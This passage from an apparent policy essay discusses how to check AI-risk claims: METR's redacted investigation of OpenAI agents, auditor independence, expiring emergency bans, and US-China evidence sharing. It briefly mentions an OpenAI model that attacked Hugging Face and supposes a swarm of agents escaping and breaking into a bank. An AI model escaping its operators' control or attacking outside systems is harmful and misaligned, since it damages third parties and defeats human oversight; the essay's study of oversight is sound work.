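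OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public, except a description of the investigation's terms. It limited the team to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. In return, the team could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they wrote that it hadn't. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn whether the investigators are content with the cuts.

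### Depending on the people you check

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. It depends more on invitations. The investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes them more believable. But it also shows how a checker can soften a report without being asked, much as Paul Pillar thought analysts had sensed what the Bush administration wanted to hear about Iraq.

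Dario Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside a company all year. They would notice incidents that the company hadn't invited outsiders to examine, and they could catch it telling the public one thing and its own staff another. But they would also make friends there and might hope for jobs. Their independence would depend on whether they could publish without the company's approval and whether the company could remove them.

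When the law requires an audit, outside auditors don't have to wait for a company to invite them. Illinois wrote independent audits into its AI law in 2026. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and have outsiders investigate or review the most serious cases. Audits are good at catching broken promises. If a company's policy requires a biology test before each release, the auditor can ask for the dated results. But an auditor who checks only the paperwork may approve a company that faithfully carried out a useless test.

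Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and fellow economists studied this problem at factories in Gujarat, India, where auditors had routinely reported pollution as just within the legal limit when it was higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits are harder because there is no simple instrument for measuring a dangerous capability, but regulators could choose and pay auditors the same way.

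Government testers aren't fully independent either. The Associated Press story in La Nación reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that the next one resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Even if OpenAI sincerely wants better testing, an evaluator shouldn't owe its budget to lobbying by a company whose models it tests. It is safer to have several evaluators who depend on different people. If one has reason to exaggerate a danger and another has reason to play it down, their agreement is stronger evidence than two reports from evaluators with the same incentive.

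### Restrictions that expire

An official who sincerely fears an attack tomorrow can't wait for an independent audit, but he can impose a restriction at once and have it lapse on a fixed date unless someone confirms the evidence. The Commerce Department could have set such a date when it suspended Fable 5.

Suppose a government issues 20 urgent bans, of which 5 are justified and 15 are mistakes. If every ban lasts a year, the mistaken bans keep harmless products off the market for a total of 5,475 days. If every ban lapses after 14 days unless reviewers renew it, and they let 12 of the 15 mistaken bans lapse while the other 3 last the full year, the total falls to 1,263 days. Reviewers might also let a justified ban lapse, so they need the authority to demand evidence and enough time to test it.

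An expiry date mainly helps with sincere errors, because it gives officials who acted in good faith a chance to learn they were wrong. It can also expose a pretext if the original evidence has been discredited and officials need a new reason to renew the ban. But it fails when the person who imposed the ban can renew it without presenting any evidence. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and for more than 40 years presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

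Nor does an expiry date help with irreversible measures such as missile strikes, which therefore need stronger evidence beforehand.

Later inquiries can find errors that a hurried review misses, as the reports on Iraq did, but only if someone has kept the evidence. An agency that acts urgently should have to preserve its test files, emails and drafts, and a company should preserve the model itself. OpenAI encrypted the model that attacked Hugging Face, which is a reasonable precaution as long as investigators can eventually run the model in a secure environment.

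### Could Washington and Beijing share evidence?

The United States and China have a better chance than most governments of catching each other's exaggerations, because neither wants to believe the other. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations. They then agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the two sides to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which does not require them to exchange evidence.

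Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, later went further in a November speech, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had co-chaired the September session and that the next one would be on 27 November.

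The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning would be fairly believable, since governments don't like to admit that one of their companies has lost control of its AI. But a government could attack on purpose and then use the channel to call it an accident. The other side would need to see the agents' logs to tell the difference, and nothing in the announcements suggests that either country has promised to share them.

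The United States and China both have reasons to withhold evidence. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials say the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, so they will be careful about what they bring to the talks. The talks are also connected with trade, and negotiators bargaining over tariffs may be tempted to hold back a warning or offer one as a concession.

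Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so outsiders can't even check the wording. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that America's technological lead was the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right about the danger, but he is also the official who would receive China's evidence about it.

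A joint test of an open-weight model would be a realistic start. The two governments could download the same Chinese model and agree in advance on the tasks and the danger threshold. Each would run the tests on its own computers and publish a hash of its results before seeing the other's, so that neither could adjust its figures in response. Neither would have to reveal a secret or trust the other's laboratory. They would find out whether their testers can agree about a model that both can examine, though they would still learn nothing about each other's unreleased models, where a false alarm could do the most harm.
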